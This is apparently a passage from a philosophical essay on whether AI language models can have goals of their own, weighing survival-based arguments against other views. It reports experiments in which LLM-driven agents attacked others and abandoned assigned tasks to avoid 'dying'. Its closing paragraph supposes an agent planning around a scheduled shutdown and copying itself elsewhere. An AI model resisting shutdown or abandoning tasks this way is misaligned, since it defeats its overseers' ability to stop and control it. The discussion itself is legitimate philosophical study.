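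Albantakis distinguishes them with integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. The theory starts from how much the state of one part narrows down the possible states before and after it. For example, suppose a switch turns on only if both of its inputs are on. If it's on, three of the four possible combinations of inputs are ruled out, but if it's off, only one is. A group of parts counts as a single unit if every part affects the others and is affected by them, so that cutting the group in two anywhere would lose some of this information. Φ (phi) is the amount lost when the cut is made at the weakest point.

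A brain whose signals travel only one way has a Φ of zero, because its later parts never affect its earlier ones. Albantakis calls it a "cascade of switches", and any line an observer draws around part of it is arbitrary. In the other brain, the two elements that affect each other form a unit with a border of its own. The sensors lie outside that border because nothing in the brain affects them, and the motors do too because they don't affect anything in the brain.

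The criterion matters for the argument from survival because it doesn't mention life, metabolism or the need to go on existing. Whether a system meets it also depends on how the system is built, not on how someone describes it. A scientist could train a program to read from an animat's brain whether a block is large or small, but this would only show that the information is there for the scientist. For Albantakis, a difference can matter to a system only if some mechanism in the system responds to it.

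She says that the animats are still a long way from having goals, and that goals of one's own certainly need a very large number of mechanisms. This is sensible, since two switches that copy each other would also form a unit, and it is hard to believe that they want anything. Her criterion therefore gives at most one condition for having goals, and even that depends on integrated information theory, which many neuroscientists reject.

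Simulating the animats raises a problem much like the one about "energy". Albantakis says that information has to be physically present to have effects. But the animats existed only in an ordinary computer, where the elements of both brains were entries in memory and the computer's circuits produced the effects. To apply her criterion strictly, someone would have to build the two brains as physical circuits and compare those.

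Evolution may still favour brains that form a unit. In the simple world, only six of the thirteen perfect populations had brains with loops. In a harder world, where the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, more integrated brains evolved. A brain with one-way signals could also do the harder task, but it would need more elements. This might explain why animals have brains full of loops, but it doesn't show that having a goal requires loops.

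Albantakis's criterion and the argument from survival can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. A robot that had to repaint itself every hour or crumble would have something to lose, but if signals ran through its controller in only one direction, the controller would not meet the criterion for being a unit that could have something at stake. A robot with the required feedback loops and a titanium frame that lasted for centuries would have such a unit but would hardly need to look after itself.

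## Since 2022: language models and the argument from survival

Albantakis evolved her animats to catch blocks, and other researchers built machines that were supposed to have needs. OpenAI designed ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to answer people, and it readily produces sentences such as "I want to help". Some of the philosophers and biologists who trace goals to self-maintenance have since argued that ChatGPT has no goals of its own. Others think that staying alive has little to do with whether something has goals of its own.

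### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains its training with the example "Elephants don't play", which continues with "chess".

1. The model starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so it might rate "purple" as the likeliest next word.
2. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and computes the error, or "loss".
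3. It changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.
4. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
5. People then rate the model's answers, and more training makes the kinds of answer they liked more likely.

After training, the parameters normally stay fixed. The model answers a question one token at a time, and each token depends on the question and the tokens before it. To turn a model into an "agent", engineers give it a store of notes, have it plan and check its work, and connect it to tools such as a web browser. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims.

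### Jaeger on goals that come from outside

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, extends his inference from self-manufacture to goals into an argument against language models.

1. An organism's first goal is to go on manufacturing itself, and nobody gave it that goal.
2. People supply an algorithm's instructions, its data and the computational environment it runs in. Even a task as general as completing phrases in a language comes from someone else.
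3. A language model therefore has no goals of its own and never will.

The first step is a version of the sufficiency claim. The conclusion also depends on the necessity claim, which Jaeger accepts when he writes that there can be no natural agency without a drive towards self-preservation.

He grants that a program can imitate self-production, since some formal systems have operations that rewrite the program's own rules. But he thinks the imitation would always leave something out, because engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. This separation lets a company copy a language model to another building and delete the original. A cell has no such division. Its genes encode enzymes that fold into shape only in a fluid the whole cell regulates, and those enzymes read and copy the genes, so nobody can move a bacterium by sending its genetic code.

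This is a good reason to deny that a language model manufactures itself, but it doesn't explain why only something that manufactures itself could have goals. The second step also depends on how one describes the task. Developers trained the model to complete phrases, just as natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet Dennett's monk can still want something other than descendants.

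In a footnote, Jaeger considers organisms that act against their own survival. He explains most such cases by the benefit to relatives or other members of the species. He does not explain human suicide this way, and says it takes considerable effort because it goes against an innate instinct. That is plausible, but it means a person can form a goal directly opposed to survival, the goal that is supposed to come first.

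He does not rule out every artefact. He predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. His argument therefore excludes algorithms on present kinds of computer but might not exclude an artificial cell.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros test ChatGPT against three conditions that Barandiaran and other enactivists proposed in 2009.

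1. An agent produces or at least sustains itself, and thereby distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. Its norms come from this activity.
3. It is the source of what it does. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement is good for the patient but isn't the patient's action.

They conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. People keep it running, and the hardware would last just as well without running a model. It is also unclear what would count as the individual, since the candidates include the text being processed, the fixed parameters and the machines. The model does not set its own norms, because its developers chose the loss function, and poor performance does not endanger it. It does nothing until prompted, but what it writes affects what it writes next, so a model with notes and tools can partly direct itself.

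Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never detects its mistakes until someone asks, although it can often find them then, but they also report that developers now build planning and self-checking into "reasoning" models. The loss function shaped the model during training and plays no part when someone chats with it, but natural selection is just as external to a bacterium. The remaining evidence is that ChatGPT doesn't have to keep itself going, which counts against its having goals only if the necessity claim is true.

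Their argument does not depend on the claim that only living beings can have goals and meaning of their own. Like other recent enactivists, they hold that a network of habits, like a metabolism, can be the basis of agency. In their example, a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because he identifies himself as a philosopher, not because the sentence will keep him alive.

This makes it harder to exclude agents built on language models. Suppose an agent can keep only ten pages of notes and loses the oldest page whenever it writes a new one. If it is cataloguing the birds of a town, it will continue only as long as it copies its note about the project onto a new page before the old one disappears. The project leads the agent to copy the note, which in turn keeps the project going. An enactivist could object that the underlying model would survive the end of the project unchanged, but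 a guitarist's body also survives if she gives up the guitar. One such loop is much less than a way of life, though it has some of the precariousness that ChatGPT lacks.

### Heylighen on acquired preferences

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, combines self-maintenance with natural selection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to the fact that an organism must keep producing itself or die. A flame also needs a constant flow of energy and matter, but he says an external force drives it. In organisms, evolution has turned such a force into an inner drive to survive, grow and reproduce.

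An animal killed by a poison cannot learn to avoid it. Evolution has therefore equipped animals with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection by rejecting harmful actions before they kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison in it can kill. People have many such selectors, from pain to social norms, and these often conflict.

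Heylighen argues that a language model produces answers rather than itself, and that its goals are subordinate to those of its users. If the power failed, he says, the model would stop without trying to restore the supply. If a chatbot writes that a conversation makes it anxious, the only trace is in the text of the conversation, and once someone deletes that text, the model is no different from before. He concludes that language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values.

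The argument depends on the claim that the need to survive is necessary for having goals and meaning of one's own. It qualifies the claim that this need is sufficient by also requiring a history of selection. Heylighen thinks nobody is yet ready to build a self-producing system as complex and sensitive as an organism, but he doesn't restrict subjective experience to biological organisms.

Adding selection to the argument creates a difficulty for Heylighen, because he also describes reinforcement learning from people's ratings as a form of vicarious selection. Selection has therefore shaped both the animal and the model, though it favoured survival and reproduction in the animal and usefulness to people in the model. But shepherds bred sheepdogs for their usefulness, and a sheepdog's urge to herd is surely its own. Heylighen could answer that breeders built on the dog's existing drive to survive.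 That is true, but he would then be assuming that this drive makes the dog's other preferences its own, which is the claim that needs an argument.

### Arguments from what a model lacks

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, two philosophers of language, think that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they use the term "Game of Lacks" for arguments that a model can't have some mental feature because it lacks something the feature requires. Their two main replies are that the missing thing isn't required, or that the model has it after all.

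The first reply works best with a known example of something that has the feature without the supposed requirement. Cappelen and Dever usually find their examples among people, who vary so much in their bodies, abilities and ways of life that few conditions hold for all of them. Such examples don't help against the argument from survival, because everybody has to breathe and eat. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether ghosts, angels and gods also count. An immortal god who wants people to be kind is hardly a known example, but billions of people have found the idea intelligible, which suggests that "having a goal" doesn't simply mean having to survive. A defender of the necessity claim can still say that, in nature, goals arise only from the need to survive.

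To explain the second reply, Cappelen and Dever imagine a murder case. If there is strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and the murderer must have owned a gun, it is reasonable to infer that Smith owned one. Similarly, if ChatGPT plainly has goals, and goals require something further, ChatGPT must have that too. They accept that this inference depends on whether the evidence that ChatGPT has goals is stronger than the evidence that it lacks the further requirement. The evidence that it lacks a struggle to survive is very strong, because a model's parameters remain on a disk whether or not the model does anything. It would be more promising to deny that goals require such a struggle.

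Cappelen and Dever also argue that training can give a model aims. Aims can come from natural selection or, as with an orange juicer, from a designer. Training resembles natural selection in that parameter settings that score well tend to be kept, while those that score badly tend to disappear. They think the resulting aims can include telling the truth, since the people who wrote the training text were mostly trying to do so. This is reasonable if an aim is like one of Millikan's proper functions, but it doesn't show that truth matters to ChatGPT.

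They go further in discussing whether anything can be good or bad for a model. In their view, ChatGPT wants to answer questions, and someone could thwart that want by deleting the model or training it on misinformation. One objection is that trainers gave ChatGPT this goal. They reply that parents also give children goals, which become the children's own. They add that ChatGPT can choose whether to try to win or lose from a chess position, and then play accordingly. Another objection is that nothing changes for the model when it fails. They answer that a person's life can arguably go worse even after death, if a project she cared about collapses.

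The last reply is the most relevant to survival, because it allows a goal to succeed after whoever had it is gone. A novelist can want people to read her book in a hundred years, even though she will be dead by then and nothing will be able to help or harm her body. This example does not show that a model has such a goal, since the novelist was alive when she formed hers.

Cappelen and Dever also asked the chatbot Claude what it wanted, and its list included understanding people and correcting mistakes. This is poor evidence that Claude wants anything, because a model trained on human writing could produce such a list whether or not it had wants. A later chapter of the book, adapted from an earlier article, even says that the AI systems we are familiar with perhaps "have nothing like desires".

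### Desires as stable dispositions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein start from existing theories of the mind. They hold that having desires requires both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act, and they don't mention survival in either condition.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence for the first condition. One example is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being told the rules or shown a board. Researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out the position from the activity inside the model. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model had apparently formed an internal record of the board. Albantakis would point out that a probe shows what information is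 available to a scientist, but Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which changing a model's internal states alters its output.

The evidence on dispositions is less clear. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the crucial question is whether a model's output is stable enough that pursuing a goal is the best explanation of it. Suppose a travel assistant recommends trains over planes. If it does so in English and French, whichever option comes first, and even when the plane is cheaper, it may well have a preference for trains. There is little reason to think so if its recommendation changes whenever the user rewords the question. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models' behavior in games suggests the kind of planning that desires involve, but they consider the data inconclusive.

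If a stable disposition of this kind is enough for a desire, any model that has one is a counterexample to the necessity claim. An enactivist would answer that the travel assistant has only a pattern of behaviour, and that trains still don't matter to it. More experiments on how stable the preference is won't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about whether stability would show that the model has a desire.

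### Agents that must find energy or die

One way to test whether current systems lack self-preservation is to see what they do when their survival is at stake. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, using a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents gather sugar on a grid. A language model controlled each agent. The agents used up energy and died when it ran out, and they could gather resources, share them, reproduce or attack one another. Masumori and Ikegami did not program the agents to try to survive.

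When resources were plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. Under extreme scarcity, agents running on the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80 per cent. In another test, the experimenters told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a zone of lethal poison. Many gave up to avoid dying, and compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on large amounts of text gives models rules of thumb that favour survival.

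That explanation is plausible, because adventure stories, news reports and game guides often describe people who look for food when they are starving and avoid poison. A model that has learned how such texts continue will tend to make its agent do the same. The agent's behaviour would then reflect what survival means to the people who wrote the texts.

Survival is also useful for almost any other goal. An agent that wants to collect sugar, for instance, can't do it when dead. Nick Bostrom and other writers on AI risk call goals like survival "instrumental" and expect very different agents to converge on them. This could explain why agents gather energy. It explains the treasure test less well, because an agent that avoids the poison doesn't get the treasure either, whereas imitation of human writing explains both results.

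An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by calling energy "blueness" and describing an agent that runs out of it as "finished" instead of "dead". If the agents then stopped avoiding zero, the original wording had probably prompted the behaviour. If they kept avoiding it, they might have worked out that a finished agent can't achieve anything. Neither result would show that the need was the agent's own.

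A further reason for doubt is that the model itself doesn't die. When an agent's energy reaches zero, the simulation stops prompting the model for that agent's moves. The model's parameters stay the same, and it can go on controlling the other agents, including the one that did the killing. An enactivist would say that the model produces a story about death but is in no danger itself. One could reply that the agent is the character, which has its own history in the simulation and does come to an end. But a character in a novel also comes to an end, and its fear of death is part of the story.

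The results only describe the agents' behaviour, so they don't show that the agents lack goals of their own, either. If a learned preference can become someone's own, as playing the piano did for the girl whose parents made her practise, then agents that learned from books to avoid death may still really want to avoid it.

### Pursuing a goal and having one

How well a system pursues a goal is weak evidence of whether the goal is its own, and this is as true of survival as of other difficult goals. A newborn baby has needs of its own but can do little about them except cry. A chess program can pursue checkmate better than any person, but on the enactivist view checkmate doesn't matter to it.

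Jaeger connects the two questions more closely. He lists seven features of general intelligence and says that algorithms can deal only with reasoning, problem solving and some forms of learning. The other four include setting goals, using common sense and handling ambiguity. He writes that a purely formal system contains no double-entendres. Yet Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with him that language models are not agents, report that these models can explain jokes, if imperfectly. Jaeger could reply that the models only mimic understanding, but they still give the user an explanation of the joke.

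Heylighen suggests how a system without values of its own could produce relevant answers. If an answer is 500 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers, too many for any computer to compare. A language model can avoid this comparison because it has learned from human writing which few continuations are plausible, and people mostly write what they consider relevant and acceptable. Dreyfus had thought that a machine without human needs could not tell which facts of the human world were relevant. On Heylighen's account, a machine can learn from text what those needs have led people to consider relevant.

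It would follow that a system can be competent without having anything at stake. Heylighen nevertheless infers that, because AI systems lack inherent values, people needn't worry about them wanting to dominate or exterminate humans. He also rejects the idea that a highly intelligent system would seek power and self-preservation as means to its other goals. He argues that a system trying to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of things, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

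This is a fair objection to a machine that plans for everything, but an agent rarely has to. Suppose its task runs until Friday and it reads in an email that someone will switch it off on Wednesday. It only has to plan around that one obstacle, and there may be only a few ways to do so. Heylighen also can't assume that values borrowed from human writing would always stop it, since that writing contains many people and fictional robots who resist being killed. If the agent copied itself to another computer, it might have no need of its own to survive, but its owner would still have trouble switching it off.
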